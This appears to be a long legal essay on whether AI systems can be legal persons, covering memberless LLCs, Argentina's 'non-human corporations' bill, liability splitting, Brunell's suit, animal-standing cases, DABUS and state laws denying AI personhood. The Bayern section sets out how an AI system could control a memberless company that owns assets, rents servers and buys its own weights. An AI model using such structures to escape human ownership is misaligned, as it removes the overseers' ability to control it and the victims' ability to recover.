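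Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon compared AI agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said these details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

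An AI agent acting for a customer on Amazon can do no more than the customer can, and the customer's access depends on a contract with Amazon. Amazon is a private company, so the First Amendment doesn't require it to admit anyone. The agent also depends on the user, who can close the account or switch to another product. Acting through a company would give an AI system more durable rights to use, particularly if the company had no human owner.

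### The memberless company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how to set up such a company in a series of articles that began in 2014. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American business whose owners are called members. An LLC is governed mainly by its operating agreement, a contract that can replace most of the default rules in the state's LLC statute. The method has four steps:

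1. A person files the papers to form an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement provides that the company will take whatever actions a particular AI system decides on.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

If this works, the company still exists, because the state registered it and nobody has dissolved it. Its operating agreement still binds it to follow the AI's decisions, so the AI controls a legal person without being one at any stage. The company can own money, rent servers, hire people and sue. It might even buy the computers that run the AI and a copy of the AI's weights.

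Bayern's argument depends on the law placing few limits on how a company makes decisions. An operating agreement can tie a decision to a share price or an arbitrator's opinion, and he saw no rule against tying every decision to a program's output.

Such a company would presumably claim the constitutional rights that other companies have, but it would have no members whose rights it could assert.

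### Objections to the memberless company

The most direct objection comes from the wording of LLC statutes. Delaware, the most popular state for forming companies, defines an LLC as having "1 or more members". Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer have argued that these statutes are written for LLCs with members, and that a company designed never to have members again defeats their purpose.

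Bayern replies that the 90-day rule is only a default. The model act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change, and this rule is not on the list, so an agreement could provide that the company continues without members. I think this is a fair reading of the list but a weaker one of the act as a whole. Legislators probably included the 90 days so that heirs or creditors could find a new owner after the last member died, and never considered a founder who wanted the company to have no members.

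Bayern also describes a method that avoids the problem of companies with no members. A founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. This works because companies are legal persons and so can be members. Software makes the decisions for both companies. Only a statute requiring a human somewhere in the chain of ownership would rule this out, and American LLC statutes generally have no such requirement.

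The threat of dissolution is also limited. States dissolve companies that stop paying fees, filing reports or keeping a registered agent to receive legal papers, but software can pay fees and hire a registered agent. Under the model act, a member can ask a court to dissolve a company that has become unlawful or unworkable, but a memberless company has no member to do so.

The remaining objection, which Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), is that judges would refuse to accept this result. That is realistic, because judges can interpret a statute by its purpose and would probably dislike the result. But they can't refuse until someone brings a case. A state office that registers a company doesn't ask who will make its decisions, and the company's bank and suppliers may never find out. The first dispute could easily be a landlord's claim for rent. Declaring that the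 company does not exist would then hurt the landlord, which gives the court a reason to treat it as real for at least that purpose. Doing so would also fit the circular reasoning that Banteka noticed in older personhood cases.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that Bayern's method works and was alarmed by it. His paper *Algorithmic Entities* argues that companies without human controllers would do best at crime, because they cannot go to prison and a company's name would hide what they are. He also doubted that any one government could stop them. Companies can re-register in another state or country, and places that earn registration fees have little reason to turn them away.

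Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to disclose their human owners have partly met LoPucki's concerns. That is now doubtful in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required this disclosure, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, the kind Bayern's method uses.

### Decentralised organisations

Some states have already written laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly on software. A DAO keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single computer controls. Its participants usually vote with digital tokens they hold.

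Wyoming let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as LLCs in 2021. The statute allowed software to manage the company but required that people be able to update the software, and dissolved any DAO that took no action for a year. In 2024 the state added a nonprofit form that needs at least 100 members. These laws make it easier for a company to follow a program's decisions, but they were written for groups of people who want limited liability. Even read generously, they leave an AI system without members in much the same position as ordinary LLC law does.

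A court can treat an unregistered DAO as a legal person even if its members never sought that status. The federal commodities regulator sued Ooki DAO, which ran an unlicensed trading platform and whose founders had told its community that decentralisation would protect it from regulators. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. Courts often recognise an entity as a person so that they can punish it, as this case illustrates, although an association of token holders fits that category more easily than a lone AI system does.

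### A pilot with a human owner

Brensing proposes operating companies for AI systems, each owned by a human-controlled holding company that would bear the final liability. The owners could reverse the arrangement if it went wrong. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union was under development when Brensing's article appeared in 2026, so it had not yet shown whether registrars, banks and courts would cooperate.

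This structure is legally much more conventional than Bayern's company. People already own subsidiaries and let managers run them, and a parent company can normally replace the management. Its purpose is new, since Brensing regards it as a transitional step that could give AI systems more independence as they earn trust. The human owners would decide whether to grant that independence.

### Argentina's bill

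Argentina's government has gone further than any American state. *Milei’s proposal to allow ‘non-human corporations’ run by AI causes concern* reports that President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced a plan for "non-human corporations" in a *Financial Times* article headlined "Argentina invites AI to free itself". On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law of 1972. Congress had not passed it by 3 July, when The Next Web examined its terms in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

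As officials present it, AI agents or robots could run a company that signs contracts and holds assets, and human shareholders would be optional. The text is more conservative. The most autonomous form in the bill is a kind of DAO, and even that needs several people:

| Person the DAO needs | Role |
|---|---|
| Promoter | Signs the founding document and is liable for obligations taken on while forming the company |
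| Administrators | Manage the company and represent it; the bill requires human beings |
| Compliance officer | Answers for anti-money-laundering rules where they apply |

The government's preliminary draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), also begins by defining a company as "una o más personas" (one or more persons) who commit themselves to contribute to a business. An AI system isn't a person under Argentine law, so it could not found a company by itself under that definition. The term "non-human corporation" is mostly marketing, because the bill would create companies that AI can operate but would not make the AI a legal person.

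The promoter's liability also gives victims limited protection, because it covers only the period of formation. Once the company is properly registered, it takes over those obligations and the promoter is free of them. A victim would then have to seek compensation from the company's own assets, or show that an administrator acted deliberately or broke the law. According to Diario Judicial (2026), the most delicate legal problem in the bill is how to attribute intention and responsibility, and how to prove anything, once a business has no human operators.

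Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to deal with instead of anonymous software. Ooki DAO's failure to appear in court suggests he has a point. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that the plan removes the accountable human that company law is supposed to provide. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

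Harari's objection applies better to the speeches than to the bill, which requires human administrators. The objection would be stronger if Congress dropped that requirement, or if administrators signed whatever the software produced. Some legislators have instead proposed the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a bill in the Cámara de Diputados that would update the 1972 law rather than replace it. That bill also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title includes the phrase "human responsibility".

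### Blaming the chatbot

The dispute in Argentina is largely about who pays when an AI system causes harm. A company's shareholders normally lose only what they invested, even if the company owes far more. Personhood for an AI system could protect the business that uses it in the same way. If the AI were the legal person responsible for an accident, the victim would have to sue the AI, and the business could avoid paying.

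In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's argument about its customer service chatbot came close to this. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay.

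The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

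The phrase "separate legal entity" was therefore Rivers's description of the argument, and Air Canada may not have meant to claim that much. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but other courts would probably reach the same result. The argument failed because the chatbot had no legal existence apart from the airline. A business that wanted to make a stronger version of the argument could put its chatbot in a separate company.

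### Cheap companies that share a model

Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, analyses what would happen if businesses did this on a large scale. Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when the people behind an AI entity would still have enough reason to be careful (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

One problem is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business runs 100 delivery robots through one company with $1 million in assets. Someone injured by a robot can collect up to $1 million. If the business instead puts each robot in its own company with $10,000, it has invested the same amount, but the victim can collect only $10,000. A legislature could require each company to hold more capital, but Zucca finds that such requirements lose their effect when owners can split their activity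 so easily. Some taxi owners have long split their businesses this way, with one or two cabs in each company. AI removes most of the remaining cost of doing so, because a new entity needs no new manager.

The entities may also share a model. Insurance works well when accidents are independent, because the premiums from 99 drivers can pay for the one who crashes. If 100 robots run on the same model, one defect can make them all fail on the same day. The developer's decision then matters most, because only the developer can fix the model. But under current liability rules, the developer bears only a small part of the harm the model's defects cause.

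Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made such banks keep at least 5 percent of the risk so they would still care whether borrowers could repay. For AI entities, Zucca calculates that the developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the entities can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, the developer would have to bear the full harm.

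Capital rules borrowed from insurance don't solve this. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability, or all but the worst year in 200. Suppose a shared defect would cause a disaster once in 500 years. That is too rare to affect the requirement, so a developer that spent heavily to make the disaster half as likely would still have to hold just as much capital. Zucca concludes that such rules can give developers almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

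Zucca argues that limited liability could still work if courts added together the liability of all entities under common control, and if developers had to pay for defects in their models and hold capital to cover those payments. These results come from an economic model, and the exact figures would change with its assumptions, but the reasoning about splitting hardly depends on those assumptions.

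Adding liability together is straightforward when one entrepreneur owns all 100 companies. It is harder for companies like those Bayern described, which share no owner and may have none at all. A court would have to decide whether 100 companies are under common control because copies of one model make their decisions. Holding the developer liable avoids that question, provided the developer still exists and nobody else has altered the model.

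## Lawsuits brought in the name of AI systems and other non-humans

On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell, a user of OpenAI's software, filed three emergency motions in a Vermont state court to stop the company from altering its large language model. He said he had identified four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the changes would harm or destroy them. He based his request mainly on this alleged harm, though he also complained that he would lose some income and his contact with the entities.

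Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, had expected a case like this. In a law journal essay, she noted that some people who had talked to language models already wondered whether the models were sentient, a question she took seriously (Forrest, 2024). According to Quartz, she predicted that a judge would one day have to decide whether an AI has rights, and that its lawyers would point out that corporations, which exist only on paper, have more rights than any AI. Brunell had no lawyer, and Judge Daniel Richardson turned him down the same evening.

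### The steps Brunell skipped

Brunell wanted a temporary restraining order before OpenAI had a chance to respond. Richardson's order in the Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) lists what the motion took for granted:

1. The entities are autonomous beings.
2. They have free will.
3. They have rights that outweigh OpenAI's right to control its software and business.
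4. They are able to make Brunell their representative.
5. Brunell has a legal right to bring claims for them.

Richardson also saw a "substantial question" whether Brunell's chat logs showed that the entities existed at all.

The law does not require all of this from every person. Corporations have rights without having free will, and newborns have rights without being able to choose a representative. The third step would be hard even for a claimant whose personhood was undisputed. A company's customers and employees are persons, but even they need a contract or a statute to stop the company from changing its own software.

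Richardson did not have to work through the list, because Brunell failed on standing. A litigant generally can't raise someone else's rights, and Brunell was not a licensed attorney who could represent a client. As for his own losses, his access to OpenAI's platform was a matter of contract, and he had given no evidence about the income. Money could make up for lost income later, so the loss was not the "irreparable" harm that an emergency order requires.

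The judge refused the emergency order but did not dismiss the lawsuit. He promised to hold a hearing after Brunell served OpenAI with the papers. What happened after that is unclear. The order, issued within hours, does not decide whether an AI system can be a legal person, and it binds no other court because it came from a trial judge.

### Which thing would be the claimant

Suppose a judge had wanted to hear from Alara. The judge would first have had to work out what Alara was.

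A language model's developer runs many copies of the same weights on many computers, and each copy produces text from whatever conversation it receives. A character results from the weights together with the conversation so far, any notes the product has saved about the user, and the developer's standing instructions, and has no separate program of its own. When the user sends another message, a different computer may process it while the one that produced the last reply handles another user's request.

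| Possible claimant | What would end it | What a court would have to order |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Deleting every stored copy | Keep the file |
| A running copy | Stopping the process, which happens all the time | Keep particular computers running |
| A character in a conversation | Replacing the model or erasing the conversation | Keep the old model available, along with the conversation |

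Brunell's four entities were apparently characters, and they may all have used the same model weights. An order freezing the model to protect them would have denied the update to every other user, including people whose favourite characters might have benefited from it. A popular service would also host too many potential claimants for a court to count.

The choice of claimant affects whether there is any lasting harm. If OpenAI kept the old weights and Brunell kept his logs, someone could in principle recombine them and continue the conversation, so the loss might be temporary. If the claimant were a running copy, the harm would occur whenever a process stopped, and a court could hardly forbid stopping processes. If the claimant were the weights, a judge would have to decide how much retraining makes them a different claimant.

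Company law avoids this problem through registration. A corporation can replace all its shareholders, staff and products and remain the same legal person, because a state office has a record of it. Nothing comparable exists for a character in a chat. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) go further in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of advanced systems makes the problem worse. Their argument concerns human-like rights, so a legislature could still register a set of weights as it registers a company, without deciding whether anything in it was conscious.

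### Guardians and next friends

The law has several ways to let one person sue for another. A guardian has legal authority, often granted by a court, over someone's affairs. A next friend is a volunteer who conducts a single case for someone who can't do it alone, such as a child or a prisoner. The next friend doesn't need an injury of their own and doesn't become a party. The NAACP used a different method in 1958, when it acted in its own name but relied on its members' rights to resist Alabama's demand for its membership list. A plaintiff who relies on other people's rights must also have suffered an injury of its own.

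Brunell called himself the entities' guardian, but no court had appointed him. He might have looked more like a next friend, who must show a federal court why the real party can't appear, have a significant relationship with that party, and be truly dedicated to its interests. Brunell had at least spent time with his entities, but he also said he earned money from them, which would make a judge wonder whose interests he was protecting.

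Most American law on non-human plaintiffs comes from cases about animals. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), the only plaintiff was the "Cetacean Community", a name that a self-appointed lawyer had chosen for all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The lawyer said that a Navy sonar system, whose pulses can travel hundreds of miles underwater, damaged the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating. The suit asked the court to stop the Navy from using the system in wartime or under threat until the government had reviewed its effects.

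The lawyer could quote a 1988 opinion in which the same court wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Two trial courts had since relied on that sentence to let animals sue. In 2004 the judges called it a dictum and "little more than rhetorical flourishes". The Sierra Club and others had sued alongside the palila and clearly had standing, so nobody had asked whether the bird did. Chief Justice Waite's remark in *Santa Clara* initially had no better support, but the Supreme Court later adopted it.

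The Ninth Circuit then separated two questions that lawyers both call standing: whether the plaintiff has an injury, as Article III of the Constitution requires, and whether a statute lets it sue. The judges found nothing in the text of Article III that limits lawsuits to human beings, and compared animals to corporations, ships and infants, all of which can sue. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but the judges thought its definitions made animals "the protected rather than the protectors". They said Congress had to state plainly that animals could sue if it wanted them to.

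### The monkey's photographs

In 2011 the photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in an Indonesian reserve, and a crested macaque allegedly took several pictures of itself. Slater published them in a book. In 2015 the animal rights group PETA, acting as next friend of a macaque called Naruto, sued him for copyright infringement. PETA's co-plaintiff, the primatologist Antje Engelhardt, had known Naruto since birth, but she withdrew during the appeal.

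In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit rejected PETA as Naruto's next friend because PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, and because the federal rules allow next friends only for human beings. Congress would have to expressly authorize next friends for animals.

After the judges' questions at the hearing went badly for PETA, it settled with Slater, who promised a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting macaques. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. PETA then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the ruling against it. The judges refused and accused PETA of using Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". A campaign group looking for a precedent, or a rival of an AI company, could use a chatbot in the same way.

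Naruto still had Article III standing because *Cetacean* bound the judges. They thought that case was wrong and urged their court to reconsider it. The monkey's claim failed because the Copyright Act does not plainly authorise animals to sue. PETA pointed out that the Act doesn't expressly authorise corporations to sue either. The Ninth Circuit answered that humans form and own corporations, and cited *Deveaux*, the 1809 case in which Marshall first let companies into federal court by looking past the Bank's name to its members.

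Judge N.R. Smith would have dismissed the case without discussing copyright. He warned that interest groups could claim to speak for animals "or objects" with no way to check what the animals or objects wanted. He reasoned that we know roughly what an infant would want, but not whether a macaque wants royalties or would accept having to pay tax on them. Smith also pointed out that a judgment can bar the real party from suing again, so a volunteer who argues the case badly could leave that party with no claim. The risk is greater for AI, because if the claimant were a set of model weights, one badly argued case could bind every system that runs on them.

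Part of Smith's objection doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can state a preference in plain English and even name a representative. But it may state the opposite preference to the next user. Its answers depend on its training and on what the user has typed, so chat logs that a volunteer submits as evidence may reflect the volunteer's own wishes.

Meltzer (2020), in *Can AI Sue in Federal Court?*, applied both decisions to a future superintelligent AI and found no Article III barrier, but also no statute that would let it sue. Meltzer, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thought Congress should pass one, partly because humans would be safer if such an AI could turn to the courts. The Article III conclusion is uncertain because it depends on a precedent that binds only federal courts in the western states and that a later panel asked its colleagues to reconsider. A lawyer would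 also have trouble describing how an update harms a model, whereas the whales alleged tissue damage and Naruto alleged lost earnings.

Losing can also be expensive. Naruto's side had to pay Slater's legal fees for the appeal. In 2017 an environmental group sued Colorado in the name of the Colorado River, and the group's lawyer withdrew the case after the state threatened to seek sanctions for filing it.

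### Thaler's inventing machine

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents around the world on a food container and a flashing emergency light that he said his AI system DABUS had independently invented. He named DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner, and he never asked a court to let a machine sue or own anything. He also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with another of his systems as its author.

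| Place | Decision | Outcome for Thaler | Wording that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, patents | *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) | Lost | An inventor is an "individual" |
| US, copyright | *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) | Lost | "Author", read alongside rules on lifetimes and heirs |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court (2023) | Lost | An inventor is the "actual deviser", and must be a person |
| Australia | Trial judge (2021), then five appeal judges (2022) | Won, then lost | "Inventor", with no definition |
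| South Africa | Patent office (2021) | Got the patent | The office checked only the paperwork |

The American patent case was the simplest. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Supreme Court had held in a 2012 case about torture victims that this word ordinarily means a human being. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, found nothing in the Act to suggest a different meaning.

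The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the D.C. Circuit looked at the Act's other provisions on authors. An author owns the copyright from the start. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse or children can inherit certain rights. Transferring the copyright requires the author's signature. A machine can't own property and has no spouse, so the court concluded that Congress meant human authors. Companies can be authors of their employees' work, but only because the Act expressly treats them that way.

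The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. As a fallback, Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had not preserved it before the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, Quartz reports. Such a refusal leaves the ruling in place but sets no precedent.

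Thaler's best result in court came in Australia. Justice Jonathan Beach reasoned in July 2021 that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and can describe a thing as well as a person. He also thought Thaler could get title to the invention by owning the machine that made it. The appeal judges unanimously disagreed the following April. They read the Patents Act as requiring every patent to originate with a human inventor, and Australia's highest court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

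The UK Supreme Court rejected the same ownership argument in December 2023. British law gives the patent to the inventor or to someone who obtained the right from the inventor. DABUS was not a person and had no right to pass on, so owning it did not entitle Thaler to a patent. The judges said they were interpreting the Patents Act 1977 and leaving it to others to decide whether the law should change. Thaler does have a patent in South Africa, but the country does not examine whether an application deserves a patent before granting it, so the grant was not a decision that an AI can be an inventor.

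Courts decided these cases by applying statutes, because patents and copyrights exist only on the terms that legislators set. Legislators wrote those terms for creators who can own things, sign documents and die. If Thaler had won everywhere, DABUS would have been listed as the inventor but would have had no power to enforce the patents, though lawyers could have cited the win in later cases.

The losses are weaker evidence about whether AI systems could have constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment protects "any person" without defining the word, and the Supreme Court has applied it to railroads. An AI's lawyer would argue that rules on heirs and signatures have no bearing on what the word means there. The government would reply that railroads, unlike AI systems, had shareholders.

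### Happy the elephant

Habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, gave animal lawyers a way around the wording of statutes because judges developed much of the law on it themselves. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, used it in New York for two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The group offered evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, plan, communicate and punish members of their group who break its rules. An appeals court ruled that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. When the state's highest court declined to hear the cases, one of its judges, Eugene Fahey, wrote that the treatment of such animals was "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy".

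*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), which opposes rights for AI, warns that language models appear to have many of the same properties as chimpanzees, including a sense of self and a form of morality. But a model's description of its feelings is weaker evidence than a chimpanzee's reaction to a mirror, because developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing about inner life, while nobody taught chimpanzees to act like candidates for personhood.

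The group later represented Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had also passed a mirror test, and sought to have her moved to a sanctuary. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against her by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022). Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and "has no applicability to Happy" (quoted in E&E News, *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*). According to Russell and Mann's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022), an animal's level of intelligence makes no difference under the ruling. The majority also worried about how a ruling for Happy would affect farms, pets and medical research, and thought the legislature should decide.

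Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent. Wilson stressed that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, and argued that a court therefore could not dismiss a petition merely because the prisoner lacked recognised rights. Rivera attacked the argument about duties by pointing out that infants and some disabled adults cannot bear duties either, yet can still use the writ. If they can, she wrote, "so too may any other autonomous being, regardless of species".

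The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Statement on New York Court of Appeals Decision* (2022) called the dissents "a tremendous victory". That December, the court refused to rehear the case.

Quartz suggests that Rivera's reasoning, which does not depend on biology, leaves room for AI, but adds that AI systems don't have autonomy in the way Happy does. I think the remedy would be a bigger obstacle. Habeas corpus moves a body from one place to another, and Happy had a particular sanctuary to go to, but a model can run in many places at once. Releasing it could mean publishing its weights, which would let anyone run it for any purpose and might leave it worse off.

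### Courts that recognised non-humans

In November 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio of Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, relief that New York's courts later refused to the elephant Happy. Cecilia had lived alone in the city's zoo since her companions died, and an association of animal rights lawyers had petitioned on her behalf. Mauricio declared her a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, relying partly on the Argentine constitution's right to a healthy environment, which belongs to people. Cecilia moved the following April.

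Also in November 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as having rights to protection and restoration. Black, Indigenous and farming communities had sued because illegal mining was putting mercury into the water they drank and fished in. The court found that the government's failure to act had violated the communities' own rights to life, health, water and food. It then recognised the river's rights as a further means of protection, and ordered the government and the communities to choose guardians to represent the river. Illegal mining continued there for years.

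India has a much older example involving a man-made object, the Hindu idol, which its courts have long treated as a legal person that can own property. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then India's highest court, ruled on a Calcutta family's dispute over where to keep its idol. It held that the idol's will about its location deserved respect and that a disinterested next friend should speak for it. In 2019 India's Supreme Court ruled for the deity Ram Lalla, who had sued through a next friend, in the long dispute over a holy site at Ayodhya. The judges said the law gives personality to an idol to protect the purpose of the people who endow it, but they refused to treat the land itself as a person.

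Intelligence doesn't explain which claims succeeded. The river and the idols have no minds, yet their claims fared better than that of Happy, an elephant that recognised herself in a mirror. Cecilia won and Happy lost, although they had similar abilities and their lawyers asked for much the same thing. The successful claims were backed by people whose interests the law already protected, such as the villagers on the Atrato or the donors to a temple. The river and the idols also had someone with recognised authority to speak for them. In the cases of Cecilia and the Atrato, the order was against public authorities and did not take a valuable asset from a private company. Happy's lawyers had no comparable interest of their own, and the zoo fought the case to the end.

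Legal recognition of a non-human can fail because of concerns about liability. In March 2017, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and made state officials their guardians. The state objected that flood victims might sue the rivers or the officials for damages, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. An AI system's guardian would have similar worries about being sued whenever the system caused harm.

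Many American states allow a limited version of the idol's endowment. People can set up a trust for a purpose instead of a beneficiary, and a named person can go to court if the trustee neglects that purpose. The model statute behind many of these laws limits such trusts to 21 years. Someone who wanted to preserve an AI system could leave money for that purpose without a judge having to decide whether the system was a person. The trustee would still need a copy of the weights or a contract with the developer to keep them, and Brunell had neither.

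## Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

Judges who refuse to recognise a new kind of legal person often add that the legislature is free to do so, as New York's highest court did in the case of Happy the elephant. But since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to rule out personhood for AI systems. Four of those states had enacted one by September 2026, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026).

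### The four laws

| State | Date | Wording that applies to AI | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Signed 31 March 2022 | "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | Prohibition |
| North Dakota | Signed April 2023 | "Person" does not include "artificial intelligence" | Definition |
| Utah | Signed 20 March 2024 | Government "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Prohibition |
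| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine" | Definition |

Two of the four laws only define a word, although Alexander and Caviola describe all four as bans. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) points out that North Dakota's definition applies only to interpreting the state's statutes. Tennessee's law works the same way. Its sponsors had also wanted to define "life" and "natural person", but the state senate cut the bill down to a definition of "person" (LegiList, *SB 837*). Such a definition doesn't clearly stop a judge from recognising an AI system as a person under judge-made law, which includes much of habeas corpus.

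Utah's prohibition covers courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. Including the legislature probably achieves little, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or pass one that overrides it.

The first draft of Idaho's bill showed how hard it is to exclude things from personhood by listing them. It denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have included human beings and corporations. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, revised the bill to specify "nonhuman animals" and preserve the status of corporations and other entities that Idaho already recognised.

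### Whether one right counts as personhood

Corporations gained their rights one at a time, so it matters whether these laws forbid only full legal personhood or also the individual rights that come with it. Utah's statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person under state law. In a lawsuit challenging the statute, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued that it prevents Utah from granting any legal right to anything that is not human.

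That reading matches Kurki's Orthodox View, on which a single right makes a legal person, and it would create a problem for existing Utah law. In Davis's *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the NhRP notes that the state's pet trust statute already treats pets as legal persons for one limited purpose, ensuring that money left for their care is spent on it. Michael Kennedy, a state senator who defended the bill, seemed to read it more narrowly, since he thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to keep functioning without making it a person.

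North Dakota's bill originally denied AI both personhood and "any right personhood entails", but legislators removed the quoted phrase. If the law is read as denying only personhood itself, the state could let an AI system hold money for a fixed purpose and still deny that it was a person.

No court has decided whether Utah's constitution allows the legislature to take the question of legal personhood away from judges. The State of Utah (2025) argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing and were asking a judge to make policy. The trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 on justiciability grounds, meaning it was not a dispute the court could properly decide. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) nevertheless described the case as pending a year later.

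### Broader bills

The enacted laws deal only with personhood. Several newer bills also list things an AI system may not do.

| Bill | What it covers | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 469 | Personhood, consciousness, marriage, property, company office, liability | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri HB 1769 | Much the same as Ohio's | Pending in June 2026 |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | Much the same as Ohio's | Not enacted by September 2026 |
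| Oklahoma's bill | Personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, not enacted by September |
| Washington and South Carolina bills | Personhood, using Utah's list of 11 categories | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky proposal | Personhood and criminal responsibility | Announced in September 2026 |

Most of these legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by September, so sponsors will probably have to introduce the bills again. Ohio's two-year session runs to the end of 2026.

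No federal statute expressly excludes AI from personhood. The Dictionary Act's silence about software leaves slightly more room for argument than Tennessee's wording does.

Ohio's bill is the most detailed. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and prevent them from marrying, owning or controlling property, or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. If an AI system caused harm, its owner or user would be responsible, or its developer if product liability law made the developer liable. Owners would have to supervise their systems, and both owners and developers would have to report serious incidents.

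Ehrett supports the bill's aims but finds it badly drafted. Its definition of AI could include a calculator, and it leaves terms such as "proper oversight and control" mostly undefined. Ehrett also thinks that denying AI is conscious undermines the bill, since no legislature has felt the need to declare that hammers are not persons.

Another provision would have weakened the Ohio bill's liability rules by exempting a parent company from paying for harm caused by a subsidiary's AI unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing. A business could therefore have split its robots among thinly funded companies, the problem Zucca identified. This would have given the business much the same protection as if the robots were legal persons, even though the bill denied them that status.

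### What the sponsors wanted

AI was a side issue in the early laws. Nichols told Idaho legislators that groups were invoking personhood to stop people from using natural resources, and that farming interests had raised the matter with her. When a colleague asked whether this had caused problems in Idaho, she said it had not and called the bill "proactive". She cited a planned Texas brothel whose robots, she said, were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman considers such stories apocryphal and the campaign a moral panic.

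Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, cited Happy's case as an example of activists using personhood as a weapon. Although Happy's lawyers lost in another state's courts, the case helped lead Utah to bar its own judges from recognizing elephants or AI systems as legal persons.

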